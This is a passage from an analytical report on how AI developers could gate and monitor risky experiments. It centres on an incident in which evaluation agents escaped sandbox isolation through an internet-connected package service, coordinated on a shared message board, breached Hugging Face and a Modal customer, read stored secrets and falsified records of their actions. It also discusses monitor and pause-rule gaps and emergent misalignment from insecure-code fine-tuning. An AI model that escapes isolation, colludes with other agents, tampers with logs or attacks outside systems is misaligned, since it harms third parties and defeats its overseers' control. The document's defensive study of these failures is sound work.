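| July 11–13 | Agents broke into Hugging Face, but OpenAI reports no alert of its own | None |
| July 16–17 | Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion | OpenAI contacted it as a customer, to ask about OpenAI's own data |
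| July 19 | A security tool flagged unusual use of internal accounts | Staff began stopping the runs about five and a half hours later |

On July 20, OpenAI connected its own alert to the intrusion, told Hugging Face and blocked ExploitGym from running at all.

The repair made before the July 7 restart fixed only the flaw that staff knew about. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) assessed the models' behaviour for METR and Redwood Research in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. The earliest runs they examined began at about 21:00 UTC on July 7. Agents were back on the internet about three hours later, by 00:06.

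OpenAI had restarted at full scale, with at least tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them eventually used a new message board. If the total was 30,000, that is 4%, so a closely watched trial of 100 agents would have had about a 98% chance of including at least one that would join the board. The real chance was probably lower, because agents often joined after finding messages from others, and a small trial would have produced fewer messages. Even so, a trial would have tested whether the agents had stopped looking for a way out, which OpenAI could not tell from the repair.

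The attack also lost momentum at about 01:30 UTC on July 12, when a large share of the agents, including the most important coordinators, stopped simultaneously. This was not linked to any known decision, and Wijk and colleagues do not know why it happened. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on July 13.

### Isolation settings that did not isolate

The sandboxes had no direct internet connection, but they could reach an internal service that supplied software packages, and that service could reach the internet. Runs could also leave traces on the service that other runs could read, which is how agents that were supposed to work alone began exchanging messages. A submission hook that read the network field would have found it correctly marked as closed, despite the indirect route to the internet.

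A stricter check would follow the connections outwards from the job:

```
reachable = every service the job can contact
repeat until the list stops growing:
    add every service that those services can contact

if the job is high-risk and the list includes the internet:
    refuse: "This job has an indirect route to the internet."

if runs that must stay separate can write to the same service:
    refuse: "These runs could communicate."
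```

This check would have refused the ExploitGym runs because the package service had an internet connection, whether or not anyone knew of a flaw in the service. It would also refuse many ordinary jobs until engineers gave them a fixed, read-only copy of the packages they needed.

OpenAI has since adopted a similar principle, and its technical controls now prohibit direct or indirect internet access for high-risk jobs, except through a service that supplies cached web content to workflows that need it. It is also putting two independent layers of network isolation around these jobs. The exception for cached content needs monitoring because in May, agents in an unrelated workload used an earlier version of that service, along with other people's exposed credentials, to write to Hugging Face.

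Closing a network can itself create a hazard if the task needs the internet. On May 8, a training task asked an agent to complete a spreadsheet using files stored online, which its sandbox could not reach. OpenAI had not meant to make the task impossible. The agent kept searching for a solution and eventually tried to attack the package service. A check at submission could look for web links in a task's files and return the task to its owner if it finds any and the network is closed.

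ExploitGym had the same problem on a larger scale. It included 198 tasks (22% of the total) that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. A developer could have removed those tasks, or at least run them separately under closer supervision.

### An alarm with no automatic consequence

The June 27 alert was correct, and staff investigated it fairly well. They identified the evaluation responsible and worked out that its agents were using the shared service to communicate and to move through the network. But the alert did not pause anything, and the run continued. The agents had gained administrator control of the service the evening before the alert, and they kept using it until their own traffic caused the outage on July 4.

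OpenAI has not explained the on-call judgement. The commentary *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* criticises the company's report for including essentially none of its employees' reasoning. One possible reason for the judgement is that hacking tests routinely trigger such alerts, as Irregular has pointed out. Staff may also have been reluctant to lose the progress of long runs. Either reason would be understandable and could easily recur under a rule that requires staff to justify stopping a run.

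On July 19, the alert came at 12:03 UTC, and staff began stopping the runs at 17:37. In between, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as keys and access tokens, and took control of an underlying machine in OpenAI's cluster. The first of these happened at 14:43, so a pause within an hour of the alert could have prevented both.

However, the alert concerned accounts on the shared service, and staff connected it to ExploitGym only later. To pause the right job automatically, the scheduler must be able to match an alert to a job. It could do this immediately if it gave each job its own short-lived credentials and recorded which job received them. Before July 5, many of OpenAI's research jobs shared one credential, which made tracing harder.

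### Monitoring as a condition of running

OpenAI already had programs that monitored models' chains of thought. They covered many of its frontier RL training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not these evaluations. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, sets out a broader requirement. As scheduler rules, it would look roughly like this:

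```
if the job is RL training or an evaluation
and the model can use tools
and the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol:
    require monitoring

if the model is Astra
and it can use tools, for any purpose:
    require monitoring
```

Astra was an unreleased model at the time. OpenAI decided on August 7 that it might have critical hacking abilities. The second rule is broader because it also covers everyday uses such as internal programming help.

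Both rules work well as code because they don't depend on the experiment's purpose. A scheduler can read the type of job and the list of tools from the configuration, and look up the model's class in a registry. The class is the weak point, because a model may already be running with tools before anyone has tested its abilities. The main model in the July incident was a research prototype that OpenAI never planned to release. A registry could give every new checkpoint the strictest class until someone has tested it.

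The monitoring has several stages. Small classifiers first inspect the model's internal activity at every token it generates. They pass anything suspicious to more compute-intensive automated investigators, which examine the reasoning, the actions and the whole sequence of events for problems such as unauthorised access, data theft or attempts to defeat safeguards. This makes it practical to check everything, but an action that the first stage misses may never reach the investigators.

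The August rules also leave out some combinations, such as a large number of weaker models with tools. OpenAI has said it wants to extend monitoring to every workload in which a model has tools.

### Pausing unless the alert is false

OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring surfaces concerning activity. The most severe alerts, such as a likely violation of a critical security boundary, follow a stricter rule:

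```
if the alert is severe:
    page the safety, security and research teams, day or night

    if they cannot show within 30 minutes that it is a false positive:
        they are expected to pause the activity
```

Under the new rule, staff need a reason to let a run continue, whereas on June 27 they needed a reason to stop it. They could not have dismissed the June alert as a false positive, because their own investigation had confirmed it. The rule would therefore have required a pause if someone had classed the alert as severe. This is not certain, however, because the alert came from a network security tool and OpenAI describes the rule mainly in connection with its chain-of-thought monitors. In August, OpenAI was still writing criteria that would cover both kinds of signal.

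A pause usually costs little compared with the harm it might prevent. At the earlier price of $3 per processor-hour, a two-hour pause would cost $384 for the bug-fixing job and $60,000 for a run on 10,000 processors. If pausing the larger run would prevent an intrusion costing $20 million, the pause is worthwhile whenever the alert has more than a 0.3% chance of being correct. But one false alarm a day on a run of that size would cost about $22 million a year, so the developer still has to define "severe" narrowly.

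An hour can also be too long. On July 11, agents first extracted internal data from Hugging Face at 04:38 UTC, and within 26 minutes they had posted working credentials for its systems on the message board. An alert triggered by that first extraction might have arrived after the credentials had spread. The rule works best when it responds to signs that appear while the agents are still looking for a target, such as an attempt to leave the sandbox.

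The word "expected" also matters, because in August the pause still depended on a person deciding to act. OpenAI was working on software to terminate an evaluation if the people it paged did not respond within a short time. Until that software exists, a run continues when a page goes unanswered, just as it would if a policy engine failed open. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) names fully autonomous shutdown for severe problems as the eventual goal. Control Room, which followed in November, makes it faster to stop a run but does not speed up the decision to stop it.

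OpenAI introduced automatic stops for customers sooner. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) announced monitors that would stop potentially unauthorised activity in the released model without waiting for staff. In ChatGPT or the programming tool Codex, the user may be able to review the action and continue, while a task sent through the API stops. A false positive is easier to accept when it interrupts one customer's task than when it halts a training run on thousands of processors.

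### Who can stop a run, and who can restart it

OpenAI's incident plan will specify who may pause or end an activity, isolate a system and approve a restart. These should probably be separate permissions. Any on-call engineer could be allowed to pause a run, because a mistaken pause delays the work by a few hours. Restarting should require approval from someone who has seen the earlier warnings as well as the latest repair. In July, the people handling the outage did not know what another team had seen in May, so they could treat the problem as a broken service and miss the pattern in the agents' behaviour.

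A scheduler could attach every alert to the evaluation, model and service involved. When someone tried to release the evaluation from a hold, the approval screen would show the sighting in May, the alert in June and the reason given for continuing. The approver would have to explain what had changed.

Stopping everything related to a model proved slow. OpenAI began stopping ExploitGym on July 19, and by July 23 staff had reported that all jobs using the family of research models were shut down. On July 25, OpenAI stopped all training and output from the main model and its derivatives. On July 29, it shut down one more checkpoint from the family, which staff had missed because it was rarely used. In August, OpenAI was still building tools to find and halt evaluations across the company by type of work, agent or task. Such tools need the lineage records described earlier, because a search for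 one model's name will not find a checkpoint that someone has renamed or trained further.

OpenAI released work gradually this time. Right after the incident, it paused research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then restored a limited, more secure way to execute code and assessed each workload separately, giving safety and alignment work priority in moving to the new environments. In mid-August, a significant number of workloads were still waiting, particularly those that involved Astra or hacking, for which OpenAI required its strictest safeguards. Reviewing workloads separately is slow, but it prevents one approval from restarting tens of thousands of agents at once.

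### What the safeguards cost

OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the inference compute (the computation models use to generate output) that it covers. If the bug-fixing job spends 70% of its 3,072 GPU-hours generating attempts, monitoring would add about 430 GPU-hours, or $1,300. That share varies considerably between workloads. The total increase in compute is unknown because OpenAI has not disclosed how much of its compute it monitors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. If monitored inference made up half of OpenAI's research compute, the overall increase would be 10%.

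The delays may have been the larger setback. OpenAI paused RL training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and held back its largest planned RL run until August 28. Some smaller experimental runs were still on hold on September 1. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that this was the first time the company had paused any AI development over safety concerns.

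The missed alarm only partly explains these delays. OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were not a direct reaction to Hugging Face alone, and its assessment of Astra would have required stronger protections anyway. Stopping early still looks like the better choice, because pausing one evaluation on June 27 would have delayed one set of test results, while the later response held up much of the company's frontier research for weeks.

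### Would the present monitor have given a day's warning?

OpenAI claims that its current chain-of-thought monitor would have caught the relevant activity and paged the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. In OpenAI's timeline, the first confirmed leak from Hugging Face's systems came at 04:38 UTC on July 11, so for the claim to hold, the page would have had to arrive before 04:38 on July 10.

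| Event | Time (UTC) | Warning before the first leak |
|---|---|---|
| Agents reach the internet | July 8, 00:06 | 3 days, 5 hours |
| Agents start a new message board | July 8, 16:01 | 2 days, 13 hours |
| Agents run code in another company's application | July 9, 08:30 | 1 day, 20 hours |
| Agents share working Hugging Face credentials | July 10, 09:41 | 19 hours |

The claim is plausible. Any of the first three events would have given enough warning, even if the alert took 30 minutes and the decision another 30. The models also wrote openly about their actions, and some acknowledged in their reasoning that they were attacking an outside company, probably without authorisation. OpenAI also tested auto-review, a system that checks an agent's actions before they take effect, and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each incident transcript tested.

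OpenAI also already knew what the monitor needed to detect in this test. While reviewing past runs, the company improved the monitor's ability to detect the kinds of behaviour seen in this incident. It has not said whether the monitor would have done as well without those improvements, which event would have triggered the page, or how often the same settings raise false alarms on ordinary hacking tests. A stronger test would freeze the monitor's settings, then run it on incidents its designers had not seen, mixed with thousands of harmless evaluations.

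A day's warning for Hugging Face might still have come too late for others. On July 9, agents entered an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company. A page to staff at 04:00 on July 10 would have been consistent with OpenAI's claim, but it would have come more than 19 hours after that break-in.

It is also unclear how much the agents tampered with records. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified the recorded results of some of their actions in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts. All the cases they found were small experiments, but they could not rule out subtler ones. OpenAI says that none of the tampering attempts it observed affected the logs that ultimately reach its monitors. The two accounts may refer to different records, but the risk of tampering is another reason to keep logs where models cannot alter them.

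### What outsiders have examined

Wijk and colleagues could not determine whether the claim about the monitor was true. The agreed scope excluded OpenAI's safeguards, response and planned repairs, and the investigators did not see the company's report before publication. They spent six days at OpenAI, where they could question staff and read the models' unredacted reasoning. They had to delegate much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, and could not rule out that it had misled them. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, though they state that, apart from the removals they note, it took out nothing important to their conclusions.

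About 700 agents took part in the attack, and more than 90% of the agents already established on the message board joined quickly. A monitor that examines each run separately might record one agent asking for help, another sharing a credential and a third using it as separate events. A stopping rule would be safer if it paused every run that can reach the same service when any run shows signs of communicating with others.

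The European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information in October and is assessing their replies before deciding whether to act, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Bloomberg's sources expect formal investigations to open in December or January. The Commission could fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales if it found a breach of the AI Act.

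The legal dispute is about whether the Act, which exempts research, covers these tests. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told MLex (2026) that the exemption should not create a "regulatory black hole" once an experimental agent leaves its controlled environment. Lawyers quoted in October doubted that the Act applies that broadly.

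If an investigation opens, the decisions of June 27 and July 7 will probably matter as much as the technical flaw. Investigators would want to know who saw each alert, what else that person knew and why the run continued. A scheduler could record this by requiring a name and a written reason whenever someone dismisses a severe alert or releases a paused run.

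## Reversed rewards and narrow fine-tuning: small experiments that a configuration check would pass

People could tell from ExploitGym's purpose that it needed watching. Other experiments use little compute and have ordinary settings, but are dangerous because of what the model learns or what its output could be used for.

### A reversed reward in 2019

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, describe an accident at OpenAI with a version of GPT-2, an early language model with 774 million parameters. They were training it to continue passages from books in a positive tone. People chose the best of four continuations, a reward model learned to predict their choices, and reinforcement learning pushed GPT-2 towards text with a high predicted score. Because this kind of training can drift into gibberish that happens to score well, the researchers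 subtracted a penalty:

R = r − β × K

Here r is the reward model's score, K measures how far the new model's text has moved from the original model's, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

A code change then introduced a bug that reversed the signs of both the reward and the penalty. Reversing the reward alone would usually have produced incoherent text, which the researchers would have recognised as a fault, but with both reversed, the penalty still kept the text natural. In effect, the model was maximising −r − β × K, which meant writing the worst-rated text that still read well. The instructions told people to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the model quickly learned to write nothing else, however innocent the opening. The researchers were asleep and noticed only after training had finished.

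If the run used the paper's usual settings, it made two million attempts of at most 88 tokens each, including the opening, and trained on each attempt four times. The formula used earlier for training compute gives 6 × 774 million × 176 million × 4, or about 3.3 × 10^18 FLOP. The bug-fixing job uses more than 1,000 times as much.

The configuration file could have been identical before and after the bug, since the fault was in the code that read it. If the experiment tracker recorded the score after the reversal, the reward graph would have risen during training, just as in a successful run.

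A short test of the scoring code would have caught the bug before launch by checking that a continuation people liked receives a higher final reward than one they rejected. Without that test, a person or a program could still have caught the bug by reading the output during training. The run would have had about 1,950 batches, so a program that read a few sampled continuations every 50 batches could have checked the run 39 times and stopped it if they were bad.

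Ziegler and colleagues suggest letting anyone who rates the text stop the training, as workers on a Toyota production line can stop the line by pulling a cord. The rating form alone would not allow this, because someone who must pick the best of four explicit passages can only pick one, and the system records an ordinary answer.

### A toxicity penalty that became a reward

Three years later, researchers at the drug-discovery company Collaborations Pharmaceuticals deliberately reversed a score in MegaSyn, their software for proposing new molecules. MegaSyn normally avoids molecules that it predicts will be toxic, and the researchers made it search for them instead. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) calls this a thought experiment that became a computational proof.

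Redirecting drug-discovery software toward toxic molecules took a little programming, open-source data and less than six hours on a 2015 Mac, according to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*. The software produced 40,000 substances, including known chemical weapons and many new molecules that might be toxic. Nobody made or tested them, so *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a later review of cancer drug design, treats the exercise as evidence of how easily someone can redirect such software, not of how dangerous these particular molecules would be.

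The job ran on a desktop computer, so it never reached a scheduler. Even on a cluster, it would have been far too small to trigger any compute cap. Urbina, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that the work "wasn't any different from something we had done before".

A settings check could have caught this experiment if the toxicity term had its own field and someone had written a rule about its sign. That rule would also flag some legitimate work, since certain cancer drugs are meant to kill cells. A risk tag would have worked better here, because the researchers were honest and knew what they had set the software to do.

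The results of a project like this are themselves hazardous, so logging needs some care. A system that copies every run's output to a shared tracker and a backup would have put the list of molecules in three places. It would be better to log the settings, the submitter and the time, and keep the output in one restricted location.

### Six thousand examples of insecure code

The drug researchers expected harmful output, but Betley and colleagues, who reported emergent misalignment in 2025, had no such obvious reason for concern. According to *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security vulnerability. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. It expressed a willingness to kill people and a wish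 to take over the world, although the training data contained nothing of the kind.

The rate of misaligned answers depends on the questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the well-known 20% figure comes from eight questions that Betley's team selected after seeing interesting answers. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the rate was 6%, which is probably the fairer estimate. As a control, Betley's team fine-tuned the model on secure code, and it did not become misaligned. This suggests that the vulnerabilities in the training data mattered, not just the additional fine-tuning.

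One pass through 5,400 examples takes about 3.2 × 10^18 FLOP, assuming that each example is 500 tokens long and that GPT-4o has 200 billion parameters, an outside estimate that Schreiber and Goldstein use. The bug-fixing job's 64 processors could do that in about two minutes.

### How far the result holds

Wang and colleagues, at OpenAI, repeated the experiment and extended it to bad advice on health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. Each set of bad advice caused misalignment, while matching sets of good advice did not. Subtle errors had a slightly stronger effect than obvious ones, which makes the problem harder to catch by reading the data. Reinforcement learning with a grader that rewarded wrong answers had a similar effect on a reasoning model, so the harm does not require a dataset of bad examples.

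Graders can be affected too. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a reward model on 1,000 harmful preference pairs from one subject inverted its preferences in seven others. Using such a model as a grader could repeat the 2019 accident without any bug in the code. The short test of the scoring code would still catch the inversion if it included examples from several subjects.

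Other results are less consistent. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, but of the 12 open models they trained on insecure code, only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B became misaligned in both runs, and three more did in one run. Those two were among the largest models, with more than 200 billion parameters, but the effect also appears in much smaller models trained on other data. Wang and colleagues cite work by Turner and colleagues in which models of 14 billion parameters gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also reproduced the effect but found it sensitive to seemingly minor properties of the data, and suggests that some of it may come from the datasets and how researchers measure it.

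One explanation is that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character from its original training text, including unpleasant ones, and that training on bad examples strengthens the unpleasant ones because they make the bad answers more likely. Wang and colleagues found an internal pattern in GPT-4o that was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the ordinary model misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better, which is stronger evidence than a correlation. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar patterns in four open models and traced them to web texts about villains and domination.

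Schreiber and Goldstein put more weight on overtraining as the cause. In five of the seven runs that became misaligned, an earlier checkpoint had learned at least 90% of the task and showed no significant misalignment. This is compatible with the other explanation, which concerns what changes inside the model rather than when.

Nobody can yet write a reliable condition for a scheduler to check. A rule against training on insecure code would have stopped many runs that turned out harmless, and would have missed the runs that trained on bad advice about cars.

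### What each check would have shown

The table sets the three experiments against the controls described in earlier sections:

| Check | Reversed reward (2019) | Toxicity reward (2022) | Insecure code (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute cap | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Risk tag | "Standard", chosen honestly | A warning before the start, if the researcher was honest | Perhaps a security label, but no hint of the wider effect |
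| Settings check | Nothing, because the fault was in the code | A reversed sign at submission, if a rule covered that field | Nothing unusual |
| Data scan | Nothing, because the ratings were sound | Little, because toxicity data is normal in drug design | Vulnerable code before training, if the scan looked for it |
| Monitoring of outputs | Explicit text early in the run | Known weapons as they appeared in the results | Malicious answers after training, if someone asked unrelated questions |
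| Log | The faulty code change, afterwards | Who ran the job and where the results went | Which other models had trained on the same data |

A data scan might catch the insecure code because the faults were so common. If a quarter of a dataset is bad, a reviewer who reads 100 random examples will see about 25 bad ones. In experiments with mixed data, Wang and colleagues saw misalignment appear once about 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. They warn that these are not safe limits, because other researchers have changed models' behaviour with much smaller amounts of poisoned data. The reviewer also has to recognise a subtle vulnerability and judge that it matters. A team building a tool to find insecure code would have a good reason to collect thousands of examples of it. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) showed that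 training data can pass a developer's safety screening and still misalign a model.

Measurements inside the model may give earlier warning. In the same experiments, the pattern linked to bad characters became noticeably more active when only 5% of the data was bad, while the misalignment score was still zero. But researchers found that pattern by studying models already known to be misaligned, and it may not respond to other kinds of problems.

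The fine-tuning on insecure code used only fixed examples, so live monitoring would have had no model output to read. The signs appear only when someone asks the finished model about something other than code. A developer could have software ask every fine-tuned checkpoint a standard set of questions unrelated to its training data, and lock the checkpoint until it passes. If 6% of the model's answers are malicious, a sample of 100 has about a 99.8% chance of including at least one, but at a rate of 0.5% the chance is only about 40%.

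Comparing each checkpoint's score with its parent's would show what the latest job changed, which a fixed limit can't do. A version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had never trained to refuse harmful requests scored 7% on the company's test before any bad fine-tuning, because of a few narrow faults such as suggesting suicide to vulnerable users. A fixed limit of 5% would have blocked every descendant of that model. Schreiber and Goldstein also compared each model with a copy trained on secure code, since any fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training a little. This doubles the amount of training, which matters little for a two-minute job.

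A checkpoint could pass the test and still be unsafe. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites experiments by Dubiński and colleagues in which three common remedies reduced misalignment, but some remained and appeared only when a prompt contained certain cues. A standard set of questions might not include those cues.

### Hazards someone knew about and hazards nobody expected

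The drug researchers knew the hazard before they started. A tag, a second person's approval and a restricted folder for the results suit that situation, because someone already knows the necessary information and the developer only has to get it recorded.

Nobody knew about the bug during the 2019 run, but reversed signs are among the most familiar mistakes in programming, so an engineer could have written the test years in advance without foreseeing this accident. The certification of RL environments described earlier also tests for kinds of fault that have happened before.

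Emergent misalignment is harder to catch, because before 2025 developers had little reason to expect that training a model on insecure code could make it hostile to people. An honest researcher would have left the danger out of the tag, and a careful reviewer would probably have approved the job. A trial on a small model might have been falsely reassuring, because few of the smaller models trained on insecure code were affected.

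A developer has to rely on the default limits described earlier to guard against hazards like this. The 2019 model did little damage because it could only write text that researchers would read in the morning. The same bug could have done much more damage overnight in a model with tools, open network access and thousands of copies.

Once someone publishes a result like Betley's, a developer that has stored a fingerprint of every training dataset could search for earlier models trained on insecure code and test those first. Repairing them may take little training. Wang and colleagues reduced misalignment in their GPT-4o model to 0.1% on the main test with 35 small training steps on secure code, though on a broader set of tests some bad behaviour did not fully return to normal.

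### Whether a language model could judge the plan

The obvious reply is that a language model can read the experiment's plan and code and consider what the experiment means, which a fixed rule cannot do. This would be affordable, since reading 50,000 tokens for each of 10,000 jobs a week would cost $2,500 a week at the earlier price of $5 per million tokens.

Little evidence appears to have been published on how well models judge the risk of a proposed experiment. The closest example may be *EthicAlly* (2025), a prototype that reviews the ethics of research plans in the social sciences and humanities. Its developers have not yet compared it with human reviewers. They also repeat a warning that researchers could learn to avoid the words that trigger a flag.

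Most of the available error rates concern correctness. Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, had a model look for faults in programs written by another company's model. Reading each program eight times, it caught 30% of the faulty general-purpose programs and wrongly flagged 16% of the correct ones. These faults were harder to catch than average because every program had already passed visible tests. On scientific code, the same auditor caught 73% of the faulty programs and wrongly flagged 36% of the correct ones. In an exploratory comparison on the general-purpose programs, GPT-6 Astra caught about 11 percentage points more of the faulty ones, with a similar rate of false flags.

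In the earlier example, where 20 of 10,000 weekly jobs are hazardous, a reviewer with the error rates for scientific code would catch about 15 of the hazardous jobs and flag about 3,600 harmless ones. Those error rates may not apply to judging risk.

The auditor's instructions make a large difference. When Dong reworded the task so that the auditor judged one step of a scientific program instead of the whole problem, false flags fell from 69% to 36%, but the share of faults caught also fell, from 88% to 73%. Two model raters judged that the specification did not settle what the program should do in 44 of the 57 faulty general programs that three families of auditor all missed. A written risk policy that refers only to "significant risk" would probably leave a reviewer with the same problem.

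Models are better at finding some of the relevant mistakes. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers, including reversed signs in equations. The best systems found 71% of the errors in astrophysics papers and 81% in machine-learning papers, and most systems had false-positive rates below 10%. Given the same one-sentence prompt, three leading models found between 12% and 61% of the astrophysics errors. Deliberate tampering may be harder to spot. A research digest, *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of April 2026* (2026), reports that the best model auditor of 11 sabotaged AI safety projects scored 0.77 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

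Dong's most encouraging result for this use concerns made-up scientific findings. In 25 cases, the report, the results file and the run log all agreed on the same wrong result, so software that compared the three found nothing. The model auditor flagged 23 of them. A model can therefore sometimes notice that consistent records describe something implausible, a judgement that a configuration check can't make.

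A language model reviewing jobs would probably have caught the toxicity experiment from a one-line description. It might have found the reversed sign in 2019 if it had read the code change, but the experiment's plan would not have helped. To flag the insecure-code experiment, a reviewer in 2024 would have needed to know about emergent misalignment, which had not yet been reported. A current model may well know about it and raise it, and could check for it in thousands of jobs whose owners have never heard of it.

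A developer could test whether models can anticipate such surprises. It would give models trained before 2025 the plan for the insecure-code experiment, mixed in with hundreds of harmless fine-tuning plans, and see whether they ranked it as unusually risky. It could repeat the test with later surprises and later models. Until someone has such results, it seems safer to let a model reviewer add a hold to a job but never remove one that another rule has imposed.
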